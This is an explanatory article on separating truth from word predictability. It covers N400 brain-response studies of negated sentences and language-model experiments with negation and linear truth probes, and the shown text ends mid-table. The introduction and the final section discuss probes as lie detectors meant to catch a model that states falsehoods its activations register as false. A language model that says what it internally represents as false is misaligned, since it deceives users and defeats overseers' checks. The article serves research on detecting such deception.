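# Separating truth from predictability in brain responses and in language model activations

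## Why truth and predictability are hard to tell apart

"A robin is a bird" is true and "A robin is a tree" is false. The two sentences also differ in predictability, meaning how expected a word is given its context. After "A robin is a", readers expect "bird" far more than "tree". If a measurement is high for the first sentence and low for the second, we can't tell from this pair alone whether it tracks truth or predictability.

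Psychologists ran into this problem in the early 1980s, when they recorded the brain's electrical responses to true and false sentences. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, now face it when they train classifiers called probes to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. One hope is that probes will catch a model that produces a falsehood while its internal state still distinguishes the falsehood from the truth. A probe that had learned to detect predictability instead would fail in the cases that matter most, because it would accept plausible falsehoods and reject surprising truths.

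Truth and predictability overlap heavily in the statements that probing researchers use. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) assembled true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" and found a correlation of .85 between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a language model from Meta, assigned to its text. The correlation was .95 for statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so truth and probability disagree on very few of them.

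### Recording a brain response

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltage difference between each electrode on a participant's scalp and a reference site. Researchers usually use 32, 64 or 128 electrodes, according to *Time is of the Essence* (Beres, 2017). The signal comes from slow electrical changes around large groups of neurons that are active together. In a typical reading experiment, the sentence appears one word at a time, so the researchers know to the millisecond when the participant sees the critical word, the one that makes the sentence true or false (here "bird" or "tree").

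The brain's response to one word is tiny compared with its other electrical activity. Researchers therefore present many sentences of the same kind, align the recordings at the critical word and average them. The result is the event-related potential (ERP), the average voltage change at the scalp after an event such as the appearance of a word. If trial *i* records *s*(*t*) + *e*ᵢ(*t*), where *s*(*t*) is the response to the word and *e*ᵢ(*t*) is noise from everything else, averaging preserves *s*(*t*). Noise that is independent from trial to trial shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so forty trials cut it to about a sixth. Blinks are large enough to contaminate the average, so researchers look for them separately. Because of the averaging, an ERP normally describes a kind of sentence, whereas a probe scores each statement.

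Most of the brain evidence on truth and expectation concerns the N400, a negative ERP deflection that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context poorly. Kutas and Hillyard discovered it in 1980 with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". *Category Mistakes Electrified* points out that most words in a sentence produce some N400. The "N400 effect" is the difference in size between two conditions. Beres notes that some surprises do not produce the effect, such as a final word in capitals or a grammatical slip like "four leg". *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2024) describes the response as large by default and smaller when the context has already activated the word's representation in the brain. On that account, "tree" produces a large N400 after "A robin is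 a" because the context has not activated it, and the response need not depend on the sentence being false.

To turn the wave into a number, researchers subtract the average voltage just before the word and then average the voltage over a window, most often 300 to 500 milliseconds after onset. Šoškić, Jovanović and colleagues (2021), in *How to do Better N400 Studies*, reviewed 132 papers on N400 responses to pictures and counted 69 windows, most of them used in only one study each. Two papers that both report "N400 amplitude" may therefore have measured somewhat different things.

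### Measuring how expected a word is

The standard measure of how predictable a word is to human readers is cloze probability, the share of people who complete a sentence fragment with that word. In the pretest for *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, 36 German speakers who took no part in the EEG experiment saw each text cut off before the critical noun and gave the first fitting noun that came to mind. If 27 of the 36 had given the same noun, its cloze probability would be .75. Some contexts narrow the choice much more than others. Across the 807 Portuguese sentences in *Filling the gap*, the cloze probability of the most common completion averaged .60 and ranged from .13 to 1.

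Cloze probability is a coarse measure for unlikely words. With about thirty answers per fragment, a word that one person gives scores roughly .03, and any word that nobody gives scores 0. "Tree" and "Tuesday" would probably both score 0 after "A robin is a", though "Tuesday" is a much odder ending.

A language model gives a finer measure, because it assigns some probability to every possible continuation. Its units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token *w* in its vocabulary the model computes a score *u*(*w*), called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

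*p*(*w*) = exp(*u*(*w*)) / Σᵥ exp(*u*(*v*))

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how a language model converts scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next word, using a vocabulary of four words and the context "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. In the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model to give higher probability to the token that came next in a vast collection of text. This training favors true statements only to the extent that people write them.

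When a word consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' conditional probabilities. In models whose tokens mark where a word begins, including the GPT family, the calculation must also include the probability that the word ends after those tokens, because the tokens that spell "bird" can also begin "birdhouse". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) shows that many recent linguistic studies got this calculation wrong. Correcting the error changed some of the measured results on sentence comprehension.

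### Activations and probes

A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output probabilities. In a 2025 chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual design, the transformer, as a stack of 12 to 96 or more processing layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list, of activations for every token position in the text. In the original transformer, each vector had 512 entries.

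In a model that reads left to right, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at "robin" are identical in the true sentence and the false one. Researchers therefore have to look for a signal of truth at the critical word or later. Marks and Tegmark mostly took activations from the punctuation mark at the end of the statement, for instance at layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model.

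A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector **h** by a weight and adds up the results and a constant *b*, giving the score **w** · **h** + *b*. The weights **w** define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction when the labels are "true" and "false". Logistic regression searches for the weights and constant that best predict the labels in a training set. The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation vector of the false statements from that of the true ones. The two directions can differ because logistic regression tilts away from any other feature that overlaps with truth in the activations, while the difference in means does not.

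Researchers test a probe on statements it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of statements it labels correctly at a given cut-off score. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

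Testing a probe on new statements from the same dataset can fail to reveal whether it tracks truth or predictability. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on a random 80 per cent of a dataset and, when testing within that dataset, used the other 20 per cent. If true statements are more predictable than false ones in the first part, they will be in the second too, and a probe that tracks predictability will score well on both. Only test material in which the true statements are not the more predictable ones can expose such a probe, which is one reason they also tested their probes on entirely different datasets.

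### Three meanings of "likely"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "likely", which can describe a word, a text or a claim.

A likely word is one that the context leads people or models to expect. Cloze probability and next-token probability measure this.

A text is likely if its words, taken together, are expected. A model's log-probability for a text is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so expected text has high log-probability and low perplexity. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08, their product is 0.008, the log-probability is −4.8 and the perplexity is 5, as if each token had been one of five equally probable options. Extra length and rare names lower the log-probability even when the ending is predictable. "The city of Ouagadougou is in Burkina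 Faso" may well have a lower log-probability than "The city of Paris is in Italy", even though "Burkina Faso" is the natural ending for the first sentence.

A claim is likely, in this sense, when a person or a model is confident that it is true. Experimenters can ask a person directly. For a model, Marks and Tegmark placed the words "This statement is:" after a statement and compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next token. These are still next-token probabilities, but the token is a verdict on the statement rather than a word inside it. A likely claim can contain an unlikely word. In one of their examples, "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", almost nobody would predict the last word, but anyone who knows that *nariz* means "nose" will be sure that the statement is true.

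Either of the first two kinds of likelihood, rather than truth, could explain a probe's success. Confidence in the claim differs from them because it is close to what people who build truth probes hope to detect.

### Crossing truth with negation

Adding "not" makes a true sentence false and a false one true, but does not change the relation between "robin" and "bird". That relation, called match here, is whether the subject and the critical word belong together regardless of negation. Polarity is whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Two critical words and two polarities give four kinds of sentence, which Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) used for ERP recordings in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*. The signals in the last column are invented for illustration.

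| Sentence | Truth | Polarity | Match | Mean signal (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.9 |
| A robin is a tree | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.7 |
| A robin is not a tree | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| A robin is not a bird | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0.3 |

With this coding, match equals truth times polarity in every row. Among affirmative sentences, polarity is always +1, so match and truth are identical and no analysis can separate them. Among negated sentences, they always have opposite signs. If all four rows contain equal numbers of sentences, match and truth are uncorrelated across the full set, and a researcher can estimate the effect of each.

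The true sentences average (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 and the false ones average (−0.7 + 0.3)/2 = −0.2, so the truth effect is 0.6. The sentences whose terms match average (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 and the others average (−0.7 − 0.1)/2 = −0.4, so the match effect is 1.0. If the researcher had tested only affirmative sentences, true and false would have differed by 0.9 − (−0.7) = 1.6. That difference is the sum of the two effects, and most of it comes from match, but it could look like a strong response to truth. Among the negated sentences, true minus false is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the false sentences have the higher signal.

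The same arithmetic predicts how a probe can go wrong. Let **t** be the average shift in activations from false to true and **m** the average shift from mismatch to match. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction **t** + **m**. Among negated statements, the true ones differ from the false ones by **t** − **m**. The probe's average score for true negated statements therefore exceeds its score for false ones by

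(**t** + **m**) · (**t** − **m**) = |**t**|² − |**m**|²

If match shifts the activations further than truth does, a probe trained only on plain statements tends to rank false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of true plain, false plain, true negated and false negated statements cancels the match direction **m** and leaves the truth direction **t**. Marks and Tegmark similarly suggest that a feature such as "close association", the tie between Beijing and China, could correlate positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones.

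Match is often a good stand-in for predictability, but not always. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, truth and log-probability correlate at −.63. But "A whale is not a fish" denies something that a person might really think, and its true ending is also easy to predict. In a set of such sentences, truth and predictability would again rise together, so researchers who use the four-cell design still have to measure how expected each critical word is.

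## Negation in brain-response studies

Three years after the discovery of the N400, Fischler and colleagues asked whether it responds to false statements. They thought readers might continually check what they read for consistency or validity, and that the N400 might appear when a check failed. "A sparrow is a vehicle" would then produce a larger N400 than "A sparrow is a bird" because it is false. But the mismatch between "sparrow" and "vehicle" might be enough to produce the effect, and the negated sentences in the four-cell design could distinguish the two explanations.

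Participants saw each sentence in three parts ("A sparrow", "is not", "a vehicle") and indicated by hand whether it was true or false. True and false sentences were equally common. In affirmative sentences, false endings produced a more negative voltage than true endings between about 250 and 450 ms after the final noun appeared. In negated sentences, true endings produced the more negative voltage. "Vehicle" therefore produced a more negative voltage than "bird" after both "A sparrow is" and "A sparrow is not", so the response depended on whether the noun matched the subject rather than on whether the sentence was true.

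Fischler's participants had noticed the word "not". Staab, Urbach and Kutas (2008), in *Negation Processing in Context Is Not (Always) Delayed*, point out that the participants took longer to accept a true negated sentence than to reject a false one, and that negation clearly affected these response times but did not affect the N400. Psychologists call an N400 with this pattern "negation-blind". Fischler's sentences became a standard test, and researchers later gave them to the language model BERT.

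### The two-step account

Fischler and colleagues explained their result with a theory of how people check negated sentences. On this theory, a reader represents "A sparrow is not a vehicle" as a supposition ("A sparrow is a vehicle") and a denial of it. The reader first compares the supposition with what they know and then applies the denial.

Clark and Chase had worked out a version of this theory in 1972 for sentences about simple pictures. Suppose a picture shows a star above a plus sign. The reader starts with the provisional answer "true" and changes it whenever part of the sentence conflicts with the picture. The answer stays "true" for "The star is above the plus" and changes once, to "false", for "The plus is above the star". In "The star isn't above the plus", the supposition that the star is above the plus fits the picture, but the denial does not, so the answer changes once, to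 "false". In "The plus isn't above the star", the supposition that the plus is above the star conflicts with the picture, so the answer changes to "false", and the denial then changes it back to "true".

If *b* is the basic time for a response, *k* the time for each change of answer and *n* the extra time for taking in a negation, the four response times are:

- true affirmative: *b*
- false affirmative: *b* + *k*
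- false negated: *b* + *n* + *k*
- true negated: *b* + *n* + 2*k*

For any positive *k* and *n*, true affirmative sentences come out fastest and true negated sentences slowest. According to Staab and colleagues, this is the most common order in verification experiments.

Fischler and colleagues proposed that the N400 reflects the first comparison. At that stage the reader is still processing the supposition, which is the same with or without "not", so "vehicle" conflicts with "sparrow" in both sentences. The reader processes the denial later, so it affects the button press but not the N400.

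If this is right, the effect of negation should appear once readers have had more time. Lüdtke, Friedrich and colleagues tested this in 2008 in *Event-related Potential Correlates of Negation in a Sentence–Picture Verification Paradigm*, using German sentences such as "In front of the tower there is no ghost". After each sentence, they showed a picture of either a ghost or another object, such as a lion, in front of the tower. Pictures also produce an N400, so the researchers could vary the delay before the picture and measure the response to it. When the picture came 250 ms after the sentence, the N400 was larger for objects that the sentence had not mentioned, whether the sentence contained "a" or "no". When it came after 1,500 ms, the N400 also depended on whether the sentence was true of the picture. Lüdtke and colleagues concluded that readers integrate negation into the meaning of a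 sentence only some time after reading it.

This would make negation an odd exception. Much evidence suggests that people understand language incrementally, using each word as soon as they meet it to interpret the sentence so far and to anticipate what comes next.

Staab and colleagues argue that Fischler's result can be explained without assuming that readers process "not" late. People normally use negation to deny something that someone might have supposed. Without a surrounding story, the fragment "A robin is not a" brings to mind only what people already associate with robins, such as being a bird, and gives them no reason to expect "vehicle". A reader who processed "not" immediately would therefore still find "vehicle" more surprising than "bird". If the N400 reflects expectation, Fischler's data show that "not" didn't change what readers expected, which is a weaker claim than that they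 hadn't processed it yet.

Some direct evidence suggests that readers register negation early. Staab and colleagues found a more negative voltage at verbs that followed "didn't" than at verbs in the matching affirmative sentences, well before the word that settled whether the sentence was true. Lüdtke and colleagues saw a similar shift at nouns that followed "no". But they noted that a reader who postpones the denial still has to keep it in memory, and that this extra load could produce the shift. The early response is therefore compatible with readers either applying the negation immediately or postponing it.

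### Licensed negation

*When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008) tested whether the earlier results arose because sentences like Fischler's were odd. People rarely have reason to say that a robin is not a tree, since nobody is likely to think it is one. A negated statement is licensed if it denies something plausible, so that someone would naturally say it. Until then, ERP researchers had studied only unlicensed negated statements.

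Nieuwland and Kuperberg wrote 320 sets of four sentences, each set built around two critical words with opposite implications. In one set, "With proper equipment, scuba-diving" continued with "is" or "isn't" and then with "very safe" or "very dangerous". Thirty students read each sentence up to the critical word and rated, from 1 to 5, how true it was and how natural it would be to say in a real conversation. The researchers discarded sets in which the raters were unsure of the truth. They ranked the rest by how natural the true negated sentence was rated, then classed the top 120 sets as licensed and the bottom 120 as unlicensed. The table gives the mean ratings.

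| Sentence type | Licensed: truth | Licensed: naturalness | Unlicensed: truth | Unlicensed: naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 4.47 | 4.02 | 4.75 | 4.02 |
| True negated | 4.52 | 3.90 | 4.77 | 1.93 |
| False affirmative | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| False negated | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.26 |

Raters considered both licensed sentences (such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous") and unlicensed ones (such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous") true, but their naturalness ratings averaged 3.90 for the licensed sentences and 1.93 for the unlicensed ones. The low naturalness ratings for false sentences are not very informative, because the researchers had asked raters to mark false sentences as unnatural.

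For the EEG experiment, 28 students read one sentence from each of the 240 sets, mixed with 120 filler sentences. The researchers analysed data from 24 students, because the other four recordings contained too much interference. Participants read silently and did not judge whether the sentences were true, which matters because making that judgment can change the brain's response. To keep participants attentive, the researchers sometimes showed a green word after a sentence and asked whether it was related to the sentence.

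Nieuwland and Kuperberg averaged the voltage over 12 electrodes towards the back of the head, from 300 to 450 ms after the critical word. They tested for differences with the *F* statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation the conditions don't explain. With 24 participants, an *F* above about 4.3 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

When negation was licensed, the N400 depended on truth. False words produced a larger response than true words (*F* = 16.46), and the difference was nearly the same in affirmative and negated sentences (*F* = 0.012 for the interaction of truth with polarity). Because match equals truth times polarity, testing this interaction also tests for an effect of match, and there was practically none.

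In the unlicensed sets, false words again produced a larger N400 than true words in affirmative sentences (*F* = 15.32), but the two did not differ significantly in negated sentences (*F* = 0.78). "Safe" and "dangerous" both produced a large N400 after "Bulletproof vests aren't very". Fischler and colleagues, by contrast, found a reversal, in which true words produced the larger response. Later papers sometimes mistakenly describe the unlicensed result as the same reversal. For instance, Spychalska, Haase and colleagues (2019), in *Processing of affirmation and negation in contexts with unique and multiple alternatives*, list it as agreeing with Fischler.

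The two results may differ because the word pairs differed in how strongly they were associated. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that "robin" makes "bird" easier to process more than "bulletproof vests" does for "safe". In the four-cell design, the difference between true and false negated sentences is the truth effect minus the match effect. A moderate match effect could therefore cancel the truth effect, and a strong one would reverse the difference. They call any such explanation tentative because the experiments also differed in how often words recurred, where the critical word appeared and whether participants judged truth.

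They took their results as evidence against the two-step account, at least as a general description of how people read negated sentences. If readers always processed the supposition first, "dangerous" should have produced the larger N400 after "scuba-diving isn't very", but it produced the smaller one. They did not rule out that readers process negation in two stages in some circumstances.

### Closer words, more time and useful corrections

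If licensing is what matters, other ways of making negation easier should not produce the same result. Later researchers have tried several.

Fischler's mismatched words often came from distant categories, as in a sentence that compared a hammer with a fish. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, reasoned that this distance might mask any effect of truth. They therefore used German sentences in which both endings were professions, such as "George Clooney is not an actor" and "George Clooney is not a singer". Participants only had to say whether a given word had appeared in the sentence.

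Among the 31 participants analysed, false endings in affirmative sentences produced a response about 0.7 microvolts more negative than true ones over the right rear of the scalp. In negated sentences, true endings produced the more negative response, by about 0.4 microvolts, but this difference was not significant. The interaction of truth with polarity was significant, so match still had an effect. Choosing closer words may have weakened the reversal, but it did not produce a larger N400 for false negated sentences.

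The true negated sentences do not seem to have been licensed. Eighty other people rated the sentences' naturalness on a four-point scale, and the true negated ones averaged 2.37, against 3.39 for the true affirmative ones. A related word had not given anyone a reason to deny that George Clooney is a singer, so the result fits Nieuwland and Kuperberg's explanation. The experiment is also a weak test of truth, because readers can be sure that Clooney is an actor but can't be quite sure that he isn't a singer. Haase and colleagues mention this problem. They also did not match the affirmative and negated sentences for cloze probability.

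In *Negation and the N400*, Dudschig, Mackenzie and colleagues (2018) asked whether readers simply need more time between "not" and the critical word. In their first experiment, 28 people read German sentences such as "Zebras are not stripy", which is false, and "Ladybirds are not stripy", which is true. In the second, 31 people read versions that began with "It is not true that", which put the negation several words earlier. The critical word was the same for zebras and ladybirds, so the word itself could not cause a difference in the response.

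The N400 was larger for ladybirds than for zebras in both experiments. Averaged over affirmative and negated sentences, the voltage was −2.54 microvolts for ladybirds and −1.21 for zebras in the first experiment, and −2.41 and −0.86 in the second. Adding "not" did not detectably change this pattern, even when the word came early.

An experiment may fail to find an effect simply because it was too small. Dudschig and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two statistical models. In one model, the N400 could depend only on the kind of sentence (about zebras, ladybirds or a nonsensical subject such as thoughts). In the other, it could also depend on negation. The combined data were about 143 times more probable under the model without negation, which is considerably better evidence that negation does not affect the N400 than a non-significant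 *F*. However, the result concerns unlicensed sentences. Nobody had suggested that ladybirds were stripy, so reading "not" a second earlier gave no reason to expect the word "stripy".

*Informative use of “not” is N400‐blind* (Palaz, Rhodes and Hestvik, 2020) is harder to reconcile with the pragmatic explanation, because negation had a purpose in the experiment. According to the University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation*, participants tried to work out the meanings of invented words, and a sentence such as "A crilge is not a fish" could correct a wrong guess. The N400 still did not respond to the negation. *The Pragmatics of Negation*, a page about the project, describes preliminary results from 13 participants in which invented words produced an N400 immediately after participants first met them, so the explanation can't be that newly learned words fail to produce one.

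Palaz and colleagues take this result as new support for late integration of negation. It also counts against Nieuwland and Kuperberg if licensing means only that the negated sentence is informative. But a correction can be informative without being predictable. Someone who has just guessed at the meaning of "crilge" learns something from "A crilge is not a fish", but may have had no particular reason to expect "fish" after "not a". By contrast, "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very" makes "dangerous" fairly predictable. This suggests that licensing worked in Nieuwland and Kuperberg's experiment because it made the true word predictable.

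### Whether licensing restores truth or predictability

Nieuwland and Kuperberg measured truth and naturalness in their pretest but reported no cloze test, so it is unclear from their data how far the true words were also the expected ones. Their discussion gives reason to suspect an overlap. They write that after "Bulletproof vests aren't very", readers would most often meet something informative, such as "comfortable" or "cheap". If so, neither "safe" nor "dangerous" is expected, and both should produce a large N400, as they did. They allowed that knowledge of what people normally say might shape expectations about the next word, or make a word easier to fit into the sentence once it appears.

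Staab and colleagues favour an explanation based on expectation and designed their experiment around it. Each of their 120 stories offered a choice. In one, Joe could have pretzels or cookies on a long flight, and he wanted something salty. The last sentence was "So he bought the" or "So he didn't buy the", followed by "pretzels" or "cookies". The true ending was completely predictable with or without the negation, since wanting something salty implies buying the pretzels and not buying the cookies. The word "salty" is associated with "pretzels", so in negated sentences the ending favoured by association is false.

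Across all 32 participants, false endings produced a larger N400 than true ones (*F* = 33.5). In negated sentences, the effect was smaller and not significant by itself, but it was not reversed. Truth and association both seem to have influenced the N400.

The average hid large differences between people. Haase and colleagues note that Fischler's participants had also varied a great deal. In 19 of Staab's participants the N400 was larger for false negated endings than for true ones, and in the other 13 it was smaller or about the same. This split alone is weak evidence, because sorting people by a noisy measurement always produces groups that differ on it. But the groups' response times, which weren't used in the sorting, differed in the same direction. The 19 also spent longer on the sentence about Joe's preference (about 3.1 seconds against 2.7, just short of significance), and their brain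 responses to it differed from those of the other 13. The two groups did not differ reliably on tests of exposure to print or of the ability to suppress a distracting response.

Staab and colleagues suggest that the 19 had worked out in advance both what Joe would buy and what he wouldn't, so they could switch their expectation to "cookies" when "didn't" appeared. The others may have had only "pretzels" in mind. Another 16 people saw the last sentence all at once and judged it as quickly as they could. True negated sentences again took longer than false ones, perhaps because these people had too little time to switch.

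Association can still explain part of such results, and Farshchi (2026), in *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts*, tries to control for it with antonyms. One context describes a patient deeply asleep after surgery, so "The patient was not awake" is true and "The patient was not asleep" is false. Because "awake" and "asleep" belong to the same domain, their association with the context should be about equal, or if anything stronger for "asleep". Preliminary results from 15 participants show a larger N400 for the false word, which a match effect like Fischler's can't easily explain.

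Nieuwland and Kuperberg had also used opposites, but in their unlicensed sentences the N400 did not differ between true and false words. Antonyms are therefore not enough to make the N400 follow truth. Farshchi's contexts also made the true word highly predictable. In the poster's third condition, "awake" was equally true but less predictable, and it produced a larger N400. This condition had no false ending for comparison. The design controls for association between words but does not separate truth from predictability.

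The 2019 experiments by Spychalska and colleagues held truth constant by using only true sentences in the main comparison. Participants watched a player divide three pictured objects into chosen and rejected ones. If the player, Julia, chooses one object, "Julia has chosen the" has one true ending and "Julia has not chosen the" has two. If she chooses two, the numbers are reversed. This lets researchers vary predictability in the same way for affirmative and negative sentences.

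In both experiments, each with 24 participants in the analysis, the critical word produced a larger N400 when there were two possible true endings than when there was one. The difference averaged about 2.2 microvolts in the first experiment. It appeared in both affirmative and negated sentences, and truth can't explain it because truth did not vary.

Spychalska, Haase and Werning (2025), in *To predict or not to predict*, varied truth, predictability and negation together in a series of picture experiments. When the context strongly favoured one continuation, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones in both affirmative and negated sentences. When the context left several continuations open, true words produced the larger N400 in both kinds of sentence. The sizes of these effects differed between affirmative and negated sentences, but their direction depended on predictability. If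 the N400 were a response to falsehood itself, it should have been larger for false words in every context.

These results weaken the strict two-step account, but they do not show that the N400 measures truth. To expect "awake" after "The patient was not", or "cookies" after "So he didn't buy the", a reader must already have combined "not" with the rest of the context. Negation can therefore affect comprehension before the critical word arrives. It seems to affect the N400 by changing what the reader expects. When it does not change the expectation, as in "A robin is not a", the N400 still follows the association between the words. Spychalska, Haase and Werning also found a long-lasting positive voltage for negated sentences in all five of their experiments, whether the sentences were true or false and however predictable the context made them.

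## Negation in language models and their probes

Some researchers study negation in language models by looking at a model's output, meaning the words it gives high probability after "not". Others train probes on the activations, which may distinguish true from false even where the output does not.

### Word predictions after "not"

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested Google's language model BERT on sentences from brain-response experiments. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Ettinger hid the last word of each sentence and left only the full stop after it, so BERT had to predict the word from much the same context as a human reader who had reached that point.

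The 72 simple sentences made from Fischler's lists of nouns have 18 affirmative beginnings, such as "A robin is a", and 18 negated ones, such as "A robin is not a". Each beginning has a true and a false ending. Both sizes of BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one after every affirmative beginning, but never after a negated one. The larger model's five most probable words after "A robin is not a" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

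This resembles the N400 pattern and is open to the same objection. Hardly anyone writes that a robin is not a tree, so even an excellent predictor of text might give "bird" a higher probability than "tree". Ettinger did not score BERT's top guesses for the negated beginnings because so many endings would fit them.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg's 16 additional items allowed a test of licensing. They include natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad". The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the true ending had the higher probability.

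| Sentences | BERT-base, affirmative | BERT-base, negated | BERT-large, affirmative | BERT-large, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Natural | 62.5 | 87.5 | 75 | 100 |
| Less natural | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

The percentages in the last two rows are all multiples of 12.5, so each is probably based on about eight comparisons. BERT-large's 100 per cent would then be eight out of eight. The difference between that and none out of eight is too large to attribute to chance, but eight sentences can easily share some peculiarity. Scores are higher for negated than for affirmative natural sentences, but only by about two sentences, which means little.

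Ettinger suspects the difference arose because BERT's training data contained more statements of the natural kind, and doubts that naturalness itself was responsible. This would fit the human evidence, in which licensing seems to work by making the true word predictable. BERT was also unreliable on the natural sentences. The larger model's top five predictions included "romantic" both for what a fast food dinner on a first date is and for what it isn't.

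Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Life after BERT*, ran Ettinger's tests on 17 models from six families, and only BERT and a compressed version of it scored zero on the simple negated sentences. RoBERTa, which has a very similar design but was trained on ten times as much text, did respond to negation. Lialin and colleagues warn that such small test sets have very little statistical power, so the rankings among the other models are not very reliable.

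### Repeated answers in recent models

Newer models still have trouble with "not" when it appears in a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions about facts, logic puzzles and images from six existing benchmarks. For example, they changed "What is the capital of Spain?" to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so any other city was a suitable answer.

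When a model had answered a question correctly in its original form, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The figure was about 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the answer changed, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. One would expect the opposite if they used their knowledge of the answer to rule it out. But the questions are odd, and a person who saw "What is not the capital of Spain?" in a quiz might take "not" for a misprint and write "Madrid". Some of the repeated answers may come from a similar reading, although the researchers screened the questions for ambiguity.

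To find out how "not" changes an answer, Yoon and colleagues examined four of the models more closely, chiefly the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They began with cases where the model had found a suitable alternative. Their main tool was activation patching, which involves running the model on both versions of a question, copying part of the activations from one run into the other and measuring how much the answer changes.

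"Not" first changes the activations at the words that name the kind of answer ("the capital of"), mostly in layers 8 to 11. In layers 22 to 25, the change spreads from these and other words to the last token, where the model produces its answer. "Not" has little direct effect on that token. The change there has much the same direction whatever the question, and at layer 22 the changes for individual questions had a mean cosine similarity of .85 with the average change (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Subtracting the average change around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases.

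In the layers after that, the model arrives at an alternative through several changes at once. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of them draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", while others draw more on "the capital of", which makes city names in general more probable. A small set of neurons also makes particular answers, such as "Paris", more probable, and these tend to be the same whichever answer the question excludes.

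This process does not reliably compare the answer the model favours with the answer to be excluded, so a model that favours "Paris" is likely to answer "What is not the capital of France?" incorrectly. The process can also be too weak to change the model's answer. In one attention head, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36 to 9 per cent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38 to 17 per cent when it repeated it.

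Yoon and colleagues tried to reverse the failures by strengthening each part. Removing what the selected heads took from words such as "Spain" changed only about 5 per cent of the repeated answers. Doubling the neurons' response to "not" changed 41 per cent, and doing both changed 42 per cent. The neurons therefore seem to matter more than the heads, but most of the failures remained even with both interventions.

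Training worked better. Let **u** be the model's logits for the original question and **v** its logits for the negated one. The researchers trained Gemma towards the target

**u** + β(**v** − **u**)

where β is at least 1 and just large enough for another answer to overtake the original. The required lead grows with the model's confidence in the original answer. Repeated answers fell from 42 to 3 per cent on the benchmark used for training and from 53 to 15 per cent on the other five, with little change in general ability. Because the target only exaggerates the response that the model already had to "not", the improvement suggests that much of the necessary information was present beforehand.

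Yoon and colleagues' description of the model is better supported than the contrast they draw between its mechanism and human comprehension. They think people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to decide what to exclude. They cite Nieuwland and Kuperberg as part of the evidence for this, but Nieuwland and Kuperberg took their results as evidence against such a sequence as a general account of reading.

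### Probes trained on affirmative statements

A model that answers "Madrid" to the negated question might still have activations that distinguish "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" from "Paris is not the capital of Spain". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on affirmative statements could find such a difference. They rebuilt a type of probe introduced by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network that can draw more complicated boundaries between true and false than a linear classifier can.

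The researchers trained the probes on activations from LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with 60 layers, as it processed statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They then tested the probes on scientific facts and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the accuracy at each layer. For the last column, the researchers added the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set.

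| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts | Negated facts after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | .81 | .37 | .60 |
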